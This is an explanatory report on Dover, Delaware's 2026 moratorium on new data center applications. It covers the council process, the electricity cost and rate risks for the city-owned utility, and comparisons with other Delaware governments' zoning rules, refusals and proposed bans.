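# Dover, Delaware's Moratorium on Data Centers

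## What Dover passed and how it got there

On Monday 12 October 2026, the City Council of Dover, the capital of Delaware, voted unanimously to stop handling applications for new data centers. Marble (2026) reported the result in *In a first for Delaware, Dover passes moratorium on data center development* for Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet. *Dover council passes data center pause amid concerns* (Myers and Landon, 2026) reported that the proposal before the council was an 18-month halt on new applications, and that officials cited possible effects on the city's infrastructure and electric rates. The city plans to use the time to study how data centers would affect Dover and to write permanent rules for them. The pause will end on 12 April 2028 if it took effect on adoption, as an August draft provided, and the council doesn't shorten or extend it.

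A data center is a building or campus that mainly houses computer servers, including those that train and run AI systems. Charlotte, North Carolina, adopted its own pause in June, and the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) uses the term for anything from an IT closet in an office building to a stand-alone "hyperscale" facility, the largest kind. The worry in Dover is about the largest facilities, for which electricity use is a better measure of size than floor space. A megawatt (MW) is one million watts, roughly what 800 American homes draw on average. The August draft referred to pending projects that might need around 35 MW or more, and 35 MW is the average draw of about 28,000 homes.

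A moratorium is a temporary legal halt on accepting or approving applications for a kind of development. It applies to future projects and doesn't affect existing buildings. In *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the City of Mattoon, Illinois, said that existing businesses can keep operating during its own moratorium. A moratorium also doesn't formally reject any particular project. When it ends, the city must start taking applications again, under whatever rules it has written by then.

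Dover also owns its electric utility. In most American cities, a separate company sells the power, and the council controls new buildings mainly through zoning. Dover's Electric Department is part of the city government, and the city sets its rates. If the council approves a data center, the city may therefore also take on a very large electricity customer and the cost of the new equipment and extra power it needs. Ratepayers were already unhappy after the council raised residential electric rates in its fiscal year 2027 budget.

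### From Kent County's rules to a draft ordinance

The immediate push for Dover's moratorium came from Kent County, where the city is located. In July 2026 the Levy Court, the county's elected governing body, adopted the county's first rules on where data centers may go. Myers, in *Kent County approves new data center rules*, reported that the rules apply to unincorporated areas, meaning land outside any city or town, so they don't cover Dover. County officials also signaled that they might ban data centers on that land altogether.

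Donyale Hall, who represents the Second District on Dover's council, argued in documents for an August meeting that developers who found it harder to build under the county's rules would look for sites inside the city, which had no such rules (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). That is a reasonable guess about how developers behave, but officials named no company that had made the move, and the inquiries they did mention may have been unrelated to the county's rules.

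Officials described the number of inquiries differently. Hall and Paul Waddell, the city's electric director, mentioned at least one small-to-medium-sized project but would not give details. Councilman David Anderson said that at least two entities had contacted the city, but that he was not at liberty to name them. The draft ordinance refers to "several inquiries" that officials had received or anticipated, which could fit either count. The 35 MW figure is also consistent with "small-to-medium". According to the draft, data centers often need tens or hundreds of megawatts, so a project can be modest for the industry and still be a serious matter for a city utility.

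On 30 July, Anderson separately asked his social media followers whether Dover should adopt a moratorium. Most replies favored one, and some called for an outright ban. People who follow a councilman online are weak evidence of opinion across the city, but he may have concluded from their replies that a pause was the moderate option.

The proposal had its first formal hearing on Tuesday 11 August, before the Council Committee of the Whole, where council members discuss business before it reaches a regular meeting. Hall and Waddell jointly brought the item, titled "Drafting A Temporary Moratorium For Data Centers". It recommended that staff work with council members to prepare an ordinance and forward it to the council. The committee agreed unanimously, which started the drafting but did not impose a moratorium.

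But a full draft already existed. It takes up about fifteen pages of the meeting packet, the City of Dover's *Council Committee of the Whole Meeting* (2026), with blanks for the ordinance number, the co-sponsors and the dates of the readings. In the sponsor's statement at the front, Hall argues that Dover needs time to evaluate the technology, changing state and federal rules and the city's own needs before it commits scarce electrical capacity. The draft would also have paused other facilities asking for more than 5 MW of new service.

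Maggie Reynolds's report on the meeting for Spotlight Delaware (2026) is the fullest account of what people said about the pause. "This is not about closing Dover's doors to data centers," Hall told the committee. She wanted the city to understand what data centers would bring before allowing them. Her sponsor's statement also says the ordinance is not meant to prohibit data centers permanently. This stated aim matters because the council will later have to show that it used the pause to study the question.

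Anderson's reasons were more about timing. He told Delaware Public Media (*Dover committee backs 18-month freeze on data centers*, 2026) that the city needed to digest changes in technology and a recent state law whose detailed regulations did not exist yet. He wanted to see how House Bill 445, which would have large energy users produce their own power in some way, worked in practice before Dover decided. He also did not want ratepayers "stuck with a huge bill for somebody else's work", and he mentioned that year's rate increase, which the public had opposed and the council had passed to help cover a $7 million budget deficit.

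Fred Neil, the council president, called electricity costs and data centers a complicated "jigsaw puzzle". A Wilmington-based company had also recently announced plans for a clean hydrogen plant in Dover, which was another factor to consider.

The item came up near the end of a four-hour meeting, after long arguments over building codes and opioid settlement money, and the residents still in the room backed the council's pause. One of them, Bill Faust, a frequent critic of the city government, did not want the city to "create another monster" in the form of overloaded electricity and water systems.

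In Reynolds's report, only Linda Parkowski, executive director of the Kent Economic Partnership, expressed caution about the moratorium. She advised the city to finish its permanent policy in less than the full 18 months because she feared businesses would take the pause as a sign that Dover was not open to them. No one in the report, including Parkowski, argued that the city should take applications under its existing rules, and no developer spoke, so the August record contains very little of the case against the moratorium.

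### The September action and the October vote

Hall said in August that she would introduce a finished ordinance by September. Anderson expected the measure to go through "planning and zoning" first. He also expected it to reach the council in October, which it did.

The committee's recommendation came before the full council on 14 September as item 28 on the agenda, the City of Dover's *Regular City Council Meeting* (2026). It was on the consent agenda, the batch of routine items that the council passes in a single roll call unless a member asks to take one out. The council was still deciding only whether staff should prepare an ordinance. According to the same agenda, the council normally gives a proposed ordinance a first reading and takes final action at a second. The moratorium had not yet reached a first reading. The only ordinance up for one on 14 September was an update of the building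 codes, with its second reading due on 28 September.

The next evening, 15 September, the agenda for the City of Dover's *Council Committee of the Whole Meeting* (2026) included an item from Hall, "Proposed Legislation Regarding Data Centers". On 30 September, Delaware Public Media published Hale's *Dover passes temporary ban on AI data centers* (2026), which would put the decision almost two weeks before the date every other source gives.

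The headline was probably premature. Its summary describes the council as "moving forward with" an 18-month pause, which is weaker than passing one. On the morning of 12 October, Owens (2026), in *Get Involved*, still listed the Dover vote among the week's coming events, and Myers and Landon described that night's vote as the final one. Hale reported the passage again on 18 October in *Dover passes temporary data center ban* (2026). All of this fits a first reading at the council's 28 September meeting and a second reading with adoption on 12 October, the same two-week interval as for the building codes before it.

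The council may instead have tried to adopt the pause in a single vote in September, relying on the emergency finding in Hall's August draft, a clause declaring that the city had to act at once. But then it would not have needed a final vote in October. The minutes of 28 September would settle the matter. Until someone produces them, 12 October is the date to use. The date determines when the 18 months began, and it could decide which rules apply to a developer who filed papers between 28 September and 12 October.

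Whether the Planning Commission reviewed the measure is harder to say. Anderson had expected a planning step, and Dover's usual route for changing its zoning text includes one. The August packet sets out that route for an unrelated change to the recreation space that builders of housing must provide:

| Step | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Committee of the Whole sees the proposed text | 10 November 2026 |
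| Council holds first reading and refers the text to the Planning Commission | 23 November 2026 |
| Planning Commission holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation | 21 December 2026 |
| Council holds a public hearing and takes final action | 11 January 2027 |

That is seven weeks from first reading to final action, whereas the moratorium seems to have taken two. The commission's dates in the same packet (20 July, 17 August, 21 December) are all third Mondays, so it apparently had no regular meeting between 28 September and 12 October. A hearing on 21 September was possible, but it would have come before the first reading, which is not the usual order, and neither September agenda mentions a referral. More likely, the council treated the pause as an ordinary ordinance, outside the zoning route, or held a special hearing. Anyone copying Dover's timetable should find out which, because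 missed procedural steps are often challenged in court.

### Whether Dover was first

Marble's headline called the vote a first for Delaware. In August, Reynolds had said more cautiously that Dover appeared to be the first municipality in the state to consider temporarily halting reviews, and would likely be the first jurisdiction of any kind to impose a halt. Whether Dover was first depends on what one counts.

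New Castle County, in northern Delaware, regulated data centers before Dover did. It adopted its rules in the spring of 2026 after months of bitter debate, and Spotlight Delaware described them as the first of their kind in the state. Kent County followed in July. Both sets of rules govern how and where a company may build, and both counties can still take applications.

Dover was also not the first to turn data centers away. On 23 July the small town of Cheswold posted a two-line statement, the Town of Cheswold's *Public Notice Regarding Data Centers* (2026), that it had received no applications for a data center and did not plan to approve any. The notice changes no law, so the town could change its mind without repealing anything, though to a developer it may read much like a moratorium, or worse. In August the city council of Harrington, also in Kent County, rejected an ordinance that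 would have opened the city to data centers (Hale, 2026, *Harrington shoots down ordinance that would allow data centers in city limits*). Marble's story on the same decision, listed on Spotlight Delaware's *data centers* page, mentions a $1 million offer that did not sway the council. Harrington refused without first adopting a moratorium, and its refusal has no end date, so for a company looking for land it is stricter than Dover's pause.

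Dover can claim the first temporary halt with the force of law, and the record supports that claim fairly well. The state could have enacted one earlier. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 353* (2026) would have stopped applications and permits for large data centers statewide until 31 January 2027. On 30 June its supporters moved to suspend the Senate's rules and take the bill up, but the motion failed 6 to 15 and the bill stayed in committee. The City of New Castle, which is separate from the county of that name, spent the summer on an ordinance setting standards for reviewing, siting and operating data centers. The city's *Planning Commission Public Hearing* (2026) put the ordinance before the public on 31 August. The ordinance's title and stated purpose do not include a pause.

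Tim Sheldon, a New Castle County councilman, said he had made a handshake deal with the developer Shelbourne to pause one project near Newark, Spotlight Delaware reported. He said Shelbourne had also agreed to consider other uses for the site. The deal applied only to that project and did not change county law.

Dover may not have been the first Delaware municipality to stop data centers by ordinance, because Frederica's town council was considering a permanent ban in early September. Councilwoman Marie Shaw strongly supported the ban, mainly because of noise. She put a data center's constant hum at about 90 decibels, compared with 55 for a normal conversation. Delaware Public Media's *Frederica Town Council could pass ordinance banning data centers* (2026) called a ban probable. If Frederica adopted it before 12 October, Dover would still be the first to stop data centers temporarily. That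 narrower claim is the more important one, because a temporary halt obliges the city to come back with rules.

Other Delaware governments have continued to act on data centers since. On 13 October, the day after Dover's vote, the New Castle County Council passed its second data center ordinance by a wide margin and with little debate, a marked change from the spring. Marble (2026), in *New Castle County approves its second data center rule*, linked the easier passage to a shift in public sentiment. By early November, the town of Milton had scheduled a 4 January hearing on a proposed ban. No data center company had applied to build there, but Mayor John Collier said town leaders wanted to look into the possible effects before deciding (Grasso, 2026, *Milton sets Jan. 4 hearing on proposed data center ban*).

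## Deciding whether to pause: electricity supply and rates

A pause makes most sense when a city doesn't yet know whether its electric system can supply a very large customer without raising other customers' bills or using power they will need. The city has less reason to wait if it knows the system can do this, and may prefer to refuse outright if it knows the system can't. This uncertainty matters more in Dover than in most places because the city would sell the power itself. In June, two months before the moratorium came up, Waddell, the electric director, told the council that public utilities were "very concerned about data centers". He said his budget for buying power would have to rise accordingly if one came to the area, according to Delaware Public Media's *Dover Electric proposes $110 million for its FY27 budget* (2026).

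### How Dover buys power and recovers the cost

PJM Interconnection runs the electric grid and the wholesale power market for Delaware and all or part of 12 other states. Dover buys electricity through that market and also signs contracts, known as hedges, that fix some prices in advance. The City of Dover's *Empowering Dover* describes how the city plans these purchases each year with The Energy Authority, a company that trades power for public utilities. For the fiscal year from July 2026 to June 2027, The Energy Authority first estimated power costs of $94 million. Waddell's department lowered the estimate to $86 million, partly because it had a history of over-budgeting for power.

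The City of Dover's *Annual Operating Budget Fiscal Year 2026-2027* (2026) divides the $86 million roughly as follows. The last column is simplified, but it helps work out what a new customer would add.

| Cost | Budget | What mainly drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | $22.8 million | Energy used |
| Energy bought through PJM | $16.0 million | Energy used |
| Capacity | $21.3 million | Peak demand |
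| Transmission and PJM fees | $17.0 million | Mostly peak demand |
| Solar power, renewable energy certificates and carbon costs | $8.2 million | Energy used |
| Managing the supply | $0.8 million | Roughly fixed |

Capacity payments go to power plants for being available when demand is highest, whether or not they run. PJM divides the cost among utilities according to how much power their customers use in the region's few busiest hours, usually on hot summer afternoons. A data center that runs near full power all year adds almost its whole load to that peak, while one that can cut back during those hours adds much less.

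Dover earns some of this money back. It owns a small power plant, and the budget includes $10.6 million in capacity credits. The plant probably runs very little, since the fuel budget is only $220,000. After the credits and the plant's own costs, the city's power costs about $77 million.

The power reaches Dover over high-voltage lines. Substations lower the voltage, and local lines carry the electricity to homes and businesses. The substations and local lines, together with staff, debt and transfers, account for the other $34 million or so of the utility's $111 million budget. The largest item in that $34 million is an $11 million transfer to the city's general fund, which pays for police and other ordinary services.

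Customers pay for all of this through their rates. Under the rates that the City of Dover (2026) set for July 2026, a household pays $11.24 a month plus 16.68 cents for each kilowatt-hour (kWh), the energy that a 1,000-watt appliance uses in an hour. A household using 1,000 kWh a month pays about $178 before taxes and adjustments. One adjustment, a purchase cost clause, applies to every kilowatt-hour that households buy. Utilities generally use such clauses to pass changes in the price of power on to customers. If a new data center made Dover's power more expensive on average, the city could use this clause to add the difference to residents' bills.

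### The rate increase and the city's reserves

Dover's residents had reason to worry about that because the city had recently closed the $7 million deficit with a rate increase and budget cuts. The approved budget includes $6 million more in electricity sales than the version the departments requested, probably because of the rate increase.

The budget only partly supports blaming the whole increase on the power market. Waddell told the council that prices in the capacity and energy auctions were still rising, even though real-time prices had fallen. The $86 million budgeted for power purchases is also 58% more than Dover actually spent in fiscal year 2025. But it is slightly less than the amount budgeted the previous year, and the general fund transfer rose from $10 million to $11 million in the same year.

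Delaware Public Media also reported Waddell as saying that energy expenses were nearly 11.5 times what they had been four years earlier. That can't be right for total energy expenses, because it would mean that Dover once bought a year's power for about $7.5 million, when it spent $54.6 million in fiscal year 2025. He may have been talking about the price of capacity.

The operating fund of Dover's electric utility should end the year with about $51 million, some $38 million more than city policy requires. The utility also has a $10.5 million reserve for steadying rates and a $17 million "future capacity reserve", which holds money rather than spare power capacity. Dover could pay for a substation from these funds, although the money would still have come from ratepayers.

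The council also cut the year's transfer for electric construction and equipment from the $9.4 million requested to $2.4 million. Nearly all of the cut came from electrical engineering projects, some of which may have been upgrades that would have added capacity for new customers.

### What a 35 MW customer would add

A data center of 35 MW, the figure in the August draft, uses about 276,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year if it runs at 90% of full power:

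35 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 276,000 MWh

Revenue gives a rough estimate of Dover's total electricity sales. The utility expects $107 million from selling electricity. If every customer paid the household price per kilowatt-hour, that would be about 640,000 MWh. Large businesses usually pay less, so actual sales are probably higher. At an average of 13.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, they would be about 790,000 MWh. Based on a middle figure of 720,000 MWh, one data center would use 38% as much electricity as all of Dover's present customers together.

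Annual sales of 720,000 MWh work out to an average demand of 82 MW. In a city with a normal mix of homes and businesses, average demand might be around 55% of the peak, which would put Dover's peak near 150 MW. The data center would raise that peak by nearly a quarter. The Electric Department almost certainly has the exact figures, and a council deciding on a pause should ask for them first.

A 35 MW data center would use as much power as 28,000 homes do on average, and Dover, with about 40,000 people, almost certainly has fewer homes than that. According to the City of Dover, the utility's largest customers include Dover Air Force Base, a Kraft-Heinz plant, Delaware State University and the local hospital. The data center might well use more power than any of them.

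The budget also allows a rough estimate of the cost of the extra power. At the current average of about $65 per MWh for energy and certificates, 276,000 MWh would cost $18 million. Adding 35 MW to a 150 MW peak would increase capacity charges by about $5 million and transmission charges by about $4 million. Together, these costs would add $27 million to Waddell's $86 million, for a total of $113 million.

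Spread over the data center's own use, $27 million comes to 9.8 cents per kWh. That number depends on the estimates above and could easily be off by a cent or more. But the city would need a number like it, because small pricing errors are expensive for a customer this large. If the data center paid one cent per kWh less than it cost to serve, Dover's other customers would have to cover a shortfall of $2.8 million a year, or about $3.80 a month for the household using 1,000 kWh.

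A single large customer could use up much of the spare capacity in Dover's local equipment, even if it paid for every kilowatt-hour. Dover has been building a substation at its Garrison Oak business park, with a planned capacity of 50 MW according to HigherGov's *Garrison Oak Substation*. A 35 MW data center would take 70% of that, and the city had other plans for it. An official told the American Public Power Association (2024) that the substation would supply the lots in the park, let the city serve more customers nearby as the area developed, and give the utility more ways to reroute power and shorten outages.

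The City of Dover's August draft contains a stronger claim, a finding that the combined demand of proposed projects "substantially" exceeds the city's available planning reserves, meaning the supply it keeps free for growth and emergencies. If the finding is correct, it is probably the best single argument for the pause. The draft doesn't give the size of the reserves or of the combined demand, and the city could support the finding by publishing both.

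### Who pays for a new substation

If the data center needs its own substation, the natural guide to the cost would be the full cost of the Garrison Oak substation, but the public figure covers only part of it. Citizens Against Government Waste's *Electrical Substation for Garrison Oak Business and Technology Park* lists a $5 million federal earmark from 2022. PJM (2023) estimated that a comparable substation near Rehoboth, in southern Delaware, would cost $10.5 million. That substation would connect an electric cooperative to a high-voltage line and serve 21 MW of growth.

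If Dover borrowed $10.5 million for 20 years at 5% interest, it would owe about $840,000 a year. The table shows what other customers would pay under four arrangements, with the cost spread evenly over their 720,000 MWh.

| Arrangement | Cost to other customers | Added to a 1,000 kWh monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Data center pays everything at the start | Nothing | Nothing |
| Data center pays half at the start | $420,000 a year for 20 years | $0.59 |
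| Data center pays nothing | $840,000 a year for 20 years | $1.17 |
| Data center makes the loan payments but leaves after five years | $840,000 a year for the other 15 years | $1.17 |

In the last case, Dover would still owe $8.7 million when the data center left. A new customer might take over the substation, which would reduce the loss. But the $10.5 million estimate may be too low, because the Rehoboth project is mainly a connection to the high-voltage line, and a 35 MW data center would also need large transformers. Doubling the cost would double every figure in the table.

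Even then, the substation would add less to bills than a pricing mistake of one cent per kWh. It would still be a large commitment for a utility of this size, because the new loan would raise the electric fund's debt payments by about 60%. The fund now pays about $1.4 million a year on bonds that run until 2034.

If a data center leaves early, the power contracts are a larger risk than the substation, and making the developer pay for the substation would not cover them. Dover would probably buy much of the power in advance, as it does for its other customers. If the data center closed and the market price had fallen $15 per MWh below what Dover had agreed to pay, the city would lose $4.1 million a year reselling the power, or about $5.75 a month for the same household. Dover could also keep paying the extra capacity charges for up to a year, because those depend on an earlier summer's peak.

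### When a large customer lowers other bills

A data center could also lower residents' bills. Much of the utility's $34 million in local costs, such as line workers and payments on existing bonds, would stay about the same if one more customer connected at one site. Anything the data center paid beyond the cost of serving it would help cover these expenses. One cent per kWh above cost would bring in $2.8 million a year, enough to lower everyone else's bills by about 2.6%.

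If the data center paid as much per kilowatt-hour toward local costs as everyone else, it would contribute over $9 million. Dover could not realistically expect that much, because a company taking power directly from a high-voltage line would argue, with some justification, that it shouldn't pay for neighborhood wires it doesn't use.

Residents gain only if the data center's price covers the cost of the new power, which may be more than Dover's present average. If the extra energy costs $20 per MWh more than the power Dover already buys, and the city blends the two into one price for everyone, a household using 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $5.50 more, even though the data center pays the same energy price as its neighbors. The data center also has to stay long enough, or leave enough money behind, to pay for whatever the city bought or built for it. The system needs spare capacity too,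 because the cost of new equipment can wipe out the gain.

A data center that cut its load from 35 MW to 5 MW in the busiest hours would avoid more than $4 million of the $5 million in added capacity charges. Some data centers can do this by moving work elsewhere or using batteries. If they run diesel generators instead, the generators expose neighbors to noise and fumes.

WHYY's *Delaware governor signs legislation* (2026) quotes an official of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, as saying that data centers are "committed to paying the full cost" of their energy. Dover would still need a contract to hold a particular company to that, and the usual tool is a set of rates written for very large customers. Delaware's new laws, which require data centers to generate their own power over a 10-year period, could also affect Dover's decision because the city would buy less power for data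 centers and sell less to them.

Even a good contract wouldn't automatically lower bills. The council could use the extra money to reduce rates or to increase the transfer to the general fund. Rush reports in *Dover Considers 18-Month Moratorium on Data Centers* that supporters of data centers in Dover point to new revenue for a city that has struggled to balance its budget. Residents who hear that a data center will help the city may want to ask whether it would also lower their electric bills.

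### Regional prices, which a pause can't control

WHYY also reported that a Delaware state study found growing demand from data centers could raise the average wholesale price of electricity by more than 80%. WHYY didn't report the starting year, the date by which prices would rise, how many data centers the study assumed, or whether it allowed for new power plants, which higher prices normally encourage. The estimate is hard to use without these details, partly because readers can't tell whether it describes the most likely case or the heaviest possible construction.

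An 80% increase in wholesale energy prices would raise household bills by much less than 80%, because energy is only part of what Dover pays for. The city budgeted about $39 million for hedges and PJM energy together. If both rose by 80%, the extra cost would be $31 million, or 29% of what customers now pay. The hedges would protect Dover from some of that increase in the first year. If only the $16 million of PJM energy rose by 80%, customers would pay closer to 12% more.

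Dover would face higher regional prices whether or not it allowed a data center. PJM's peak demand is more than 150,000 MW, and adding 35 MW would barely change it. Waddell told the council in June that data centers elsewhere in the region were already affecting what Dover pays. The state study therefore gives little support to Dover's moratorium. However, the pause can keep the city from promising power to a large customer at a price that later proves too low, and this protection is more valuable when regional prices are more uncertain.

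### Who else wants the power

There is little evidence that data centers are coming to Dover. Hall and Waddell's "at least one" and Anderson's "at least two" can both be true, but none of them said how serious the inquiries were. The August draft is less consistent. Its findings refer to inquiries received or anticipated, but the clause that justifies emergency action describes "multiple inquiries" as "presently pending", which would exclude anticipated ones. The draft also covered other large users of power, so its count may include projects that aren't data centers.

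Developers also often ask several utilities about the same project and build it only once, so even a real inquiry may not lead to a data center in Dover. None of this would support a forecast of Dover's electricity demand, but the city can justify studying the question without one, because a single 35 MW customer would be enough to change its power budget.

The hydrogen plant is a more definite competitor because the company behind it has announced its plans. The city had been preparing for this kind of industry, and its agenda for 13 July included a final reading of changes to four industrial and manufacturing zones to address clean hydrogen. Rush described the plant as another potential large user of electricity and water, but its power demand isn't public. If it makes hydrogen by splitting water with electricity, it will need roughly 50 to 55 kWh per kilogram. A plant producing 10 metric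 tons a day would then draw more than 20 MW around the clock. Together with a 35 MW data center, it would need more power than the Garrison Oak substation could supply.

The draft names hydrogen first among the industries Dover wants to keep power available for, followed by aviation maintenance, cargo, manufacturing and housing. The argument is that these would bring more jobs than a data center using the same electricity. That is probably true of manufacturing and aviation, but it is less obvious for hydrogen, because hydrogen plants also use a lot of power and may employ few people once running. If jobs are the reason for holding capacity back, Dover should compare jobs per megawatt for every large applicant, including those in the industries it favors.

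Water is a smaller concern, though it could matter in summer. Dover uses an average of 5.5 million gallons a day and as much as 9 million in the summer months, all from wells, according to an older description by the city. A 35 MW data center that cools its servers by evaporating water might use around 360,000 gallons a day, assuming a typical 1.8 liters per kWh. That is 6 or 7% of the city's average, and the data center would need the most water on hot days, when other customers do too. Systems that recirculate their cooling water use far less, but they generally need more electricity, so a strict limit on water could make peak electricity demand worse.

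## Choosing between a pause, zoning rules and a ban

Dover's council could have written permanent rules straight away or banned data centers. Other Delaware governments tried or considered both options in 2025 and 2026, and a state senator tried to pause large data centers statewide. The table compares these measures with Dover's. The time taken runs from the first formal proposal to the decision, except in Harrington, where it covers the months the city spent studying the question.

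| Measure | What it stops | Time taken | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Castle County: zoning rules | New projects that break limits on location, cooling and noise | 7 months | Projects that developers had already filed |
| Kent County: zoning rules | New projects outside two industrial zones or too near homes | 7 weeks | Projects in cities and towns |
| City of New Castle: draft zoning rules | Projects that fail a case-by-case review | Adoption unclear | Projects that pass the review |
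| Harrington: refusal to change its zoning | All data centers in the city | 10 months | A later council could change the zoning |
| Frederica: proposed ban | All data centers in the town | Outcome unclear | Land outside the town |
| Senate Bill 353: statewide pause | Large data centers across Delaware for seven months | Failed the day it was introduced | Everything after January 2027 |
| Dover: citywide pause | New applications for up to 18 months | 2 months | What the permanent rules will be |

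### New Castle County's rules and the projects they missed

New Castle County wrote its rules because of Project Washington, a campus of 11 data center buildings near Delaware City. Starwood Digital Ventures submitted the plans in the summer of 2025. The campus would need 1,200 MW, about 34 times the 35 MW in Dover's August draft. Councilman Dave Carter estimated that it could use 8 to 11 million MWh a year, according to WHYY's *Delaware data center proposal continues to face public opposition*. All of Delaware's customers together use about 11.3 million. The top of Carter's range is slightly too high, because using 1,200 MW nonstop for a year comes to 10.5 million MWh, but even the bottom is about 70% of the state's current use.

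Carter introduced his ordinance on 5 August 2025. The opening clauses of New Castle County's *Ordinance No. 25-101* (2025) cite an "unprecedented proposal" of about 6 million square feet and the county's lack of specific rules for the largest data centers. Until then, the county had treated data centers as ordinary light industry.

The first version would have required a special permit for new data centers or expansions of more than 20,000 square feet, kept them 1,000 feet from residential areas and limited their noise to 55 decibels. Carter rewrote it twice to win votes. Under the final version, a developer who submits a noise study can build within 500 feet of a home. The ordinance limits noise through existing county code, which forbids a development from being louder than the site was before. On a quiet site, that limit could be stricter than 55 decibels, although Spotlight Delaware reported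 the change as a concession. Developers must also use closed-loop cooling, which reuses water, and set aside money to dismantle the data center if it closes.

The largest concession was to exempt projects that developers had already proposed. Councilman Penrose Hollins told Spotlight Delaware he would support the ordinance once Carter removed the part that applied to those projects, and Councilwoman Valerie George said she would consider it. Marissa McClenton of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, called the exemption "deeply unfair".

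The council passed the ordinance 12 to 0, with one member absent, on 10 March 2026 after nearly four hours of debate and public comment. Councilman John Cartier proposed applying the rules to projects from 5 August 2025 onward, but withdrew the amendment. Councilwoman Janet Kilpatrick proposed an amendment to explicitly protect pending projects because she feared lawsuits, according to WHYY's *‘A modest start’*. "We're probably getting sued either way," Councilman Kevin Caneco replied, and she withdrew her amendment too. Before the vote, the council agreed that the rules would take effect when the county executive signed them and that developers with pending applications could follow them voluntarily.

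Chadds Ford Live's *New Castle County Council Approves New Data Center Rules* put the number of exempt projects at six to eight, while WHYY counted at least two. They may have counted early plans differently, because it isn't always clear that a project is a data center. Before the rules passed, a developer had filed plans for 3.6 million square feet of warehouses near the St. Georges Bridge. The project's engineers later indicated that the buildings might house a data center instead, and Carter himself didn't know whether the new rules would apply.

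The exemption also weakened the county's position on the data center project near Newark, which Councilman Tim Sheldon persuaded the developer, Shelbourne, to pause. Their handshake deal depends on the county approving an early-stage plan that would keep the land under the old zoning rules. If Shelbourne changes its mind, it can return to its design for an 850,000-square-foot campus without following the new rules. Sheldon told Spotlight Delaware that the deal might not outlast his time in office.

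A state law stopped Project Washington. The Coastal Zone Act of 1971 prohibits new heavy industry along Delaware's shorelines, and in February 2026 Environmental Secretary Greg Patterson ruled that the project violated it, citing its 516 backup diesel generators and 2.5 million gallons of stored fuel. Starwood had reported that the generators could run for at most 500 hours a year. Patterson found that, on that assumption, the campus could emit more nitrogen oxides than any other industrial site in the zone except the Delaware City refinery.

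Starwood appealed to a state board, where its experts testified that the generators would very likely run for less than 20 hours a year. A former PJM director replied that shortages on the regional grid could make data centers use their generators more often than in the past. The board unanimously upheld the ruling on 26 March (Marble, 2026, *Delaware City data center environmental denial upheld by state board*). Starwood then appealed to the Delaware Superior Court but withdrew in early July, two days after the legislature passed new data center laws.

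The project can't go ahead in its current design. Marble (2026) reports in *Project Washington pulls appeal, data center won’t proceed under current plan* that Starwood still says it is looking for "a pathway forward". Since the ruling was based on the diesel generators, the company might propose a different source of backup power. It has said it would follow the county's new rules voluntarily, but the ordinance doesn't require it to.

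Other governments can't count on the Coastal Zone Act to make up for late zoning rules, because some sites, such as the one in Newark, are outside the coastal zone. New Castle County's experience is probably the best Delaware argument for pausing before writing rules, because several more data center proposals arrived in the state after Starwood's. A pause in August 2025 could have prevented new applications under the old code while the council argued. It would have had little effect on Project Washington unless the county had also applied it to plans already filed.

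### Automatic approval or case-by-case review

Kent County moved much faster. The Levy Court discussed its ordinance at a workshop on 2 June 2026 (Kent County, 2026) and passed it unanimously on 21 July. The Kent Economic Partnership, which promotes business in the county, helped draft it. Planners also borrowed from recent rules in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has a very large number of data centers.

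The ordinance allows data centers in two industrial zones. Buildings must be at least 300 feet from residential zones, and generators and cooling towers at least 400 feet, according to the Sierra Club's *Counting on Kent* (2026). Developers must also plant trees or bushes as a screen, meet a noise limit and provide written statements from the water and electric utilities about the project's effects on their systems.

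A project that meets these conditions gets by-right approval, which means it goes ahead without a discretionary vote. Residents and some commissioners objected to this at the July meeting. The county could instead make data centers a conditional use, which it would allow only after reviewing each case, usually with a public hearing. Commissioner Jody Sweeney told WBOC, a local television station, that he was trying to end by-right approval. He also thought the 55-decibel noise limit was too high.

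Even for by-right approval in Kent County, developers must obtain "letters of no objection" from the county, environmental regulators and other agencies, Spotlight Delaware reported. An agency might hold up a project without any hearing by withholding its letter. Residents would then have little say and the developer little chance to respond, so a public review could be fairer to both.

Kent County's code already allowed data centers, though some residents thought the new ordinance would allow them for the first time. The ordinance added restrictions, as Delaware Public Media's *Kent County Levy Court passes new ordinance to place restrictions* explained. If the Levy Court had rejected it, developers would have faced fewer limits.

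The City of New Castle's *Ordinance No. 2026-568* (2026) would require case-by-case review. A developer would need a special exception from the Board of Adjustment, which hears zoning cases. No part of a data center could be within 1,000 feet of residential land, a school or a daycare center, and its noise could not raise existing levels there by more than 5 decibels. The developer would also have to study low-frequency noise, which ordinary decibel limits tend to understate. After approval, the operator would report to the city every three years on whether it still met the conditions. The published text has no signatures or dates for its readings, so it isn't clear whether the council adopted it.

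This is the most detailed of the Delaware texts and a useful model for Dover, but some of its provisions would work differently there. The developer must submit a statement from the electric utility that it has enough capacity. In Dover, that statement would come from the city's own Electric Department, which first has to find out whether it does. The statement also wouldn't settle what the data center will pay for power.

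The draft also bars operators from running emergency generators just to reduce their demand on the grid at busy times. In Dover, that would rule out one way a data center could lower the city's capacity charges.

### Refusing data centers and banning them

Harrington could take its time because its zoning code didn't allow data centers. The council spent about ten months studying whether to make them a conditional use, according to Hale, and voted unanimously against it on 17 August. Myers explains in *Harrington City Council rejects data center ordinance after heated community meeting* that a yes vote would not have approved a particular project. A developer had been looking at a former Burris Logistics site in the city but would still have had to apply.

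The council also turned down a $1 million offer. The headline that mentions the offer doesn't give its terms, so it is hard to judge. If Dover charged a 35 MW data center one cent per kWh less than it cost to serve, the city's other customers would lose $1 million in about four months. A single payment of that size would therefore be a poor reason for Dover to accept a weak power contract.

A refusal like Harrington's needs no new law, but it works only where the code already keeps data centers out. Frederica's council considered an explicit ban, which would remove any doubt about what the code means, but the outcome is unclear. The town had previously paused development in general. When Dagsboro, in southern Delaware, considered a development moratorium in April 2025, its mayor said Frederica had recently adopted one, according to the Town of Dagsboro's *Town Council Meeting Minutes 04.21.25*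 (2025). If Frederica's pause covered industrial buildings, it would have stopped data centers too, and Dover's claim to be first would hold only for pauses aimed at data centers.

Kent County was less sure that it could ban data centers. At the July meeting, its attorney said officials were reviewing whether a complete ban was viable, and WBOC reported that they were also considering a temporary moratorium. The county has not announced the result of the review, so the Levy Court's interest in a ban is not yet evidence that a Delaware county has the power to adopt one.

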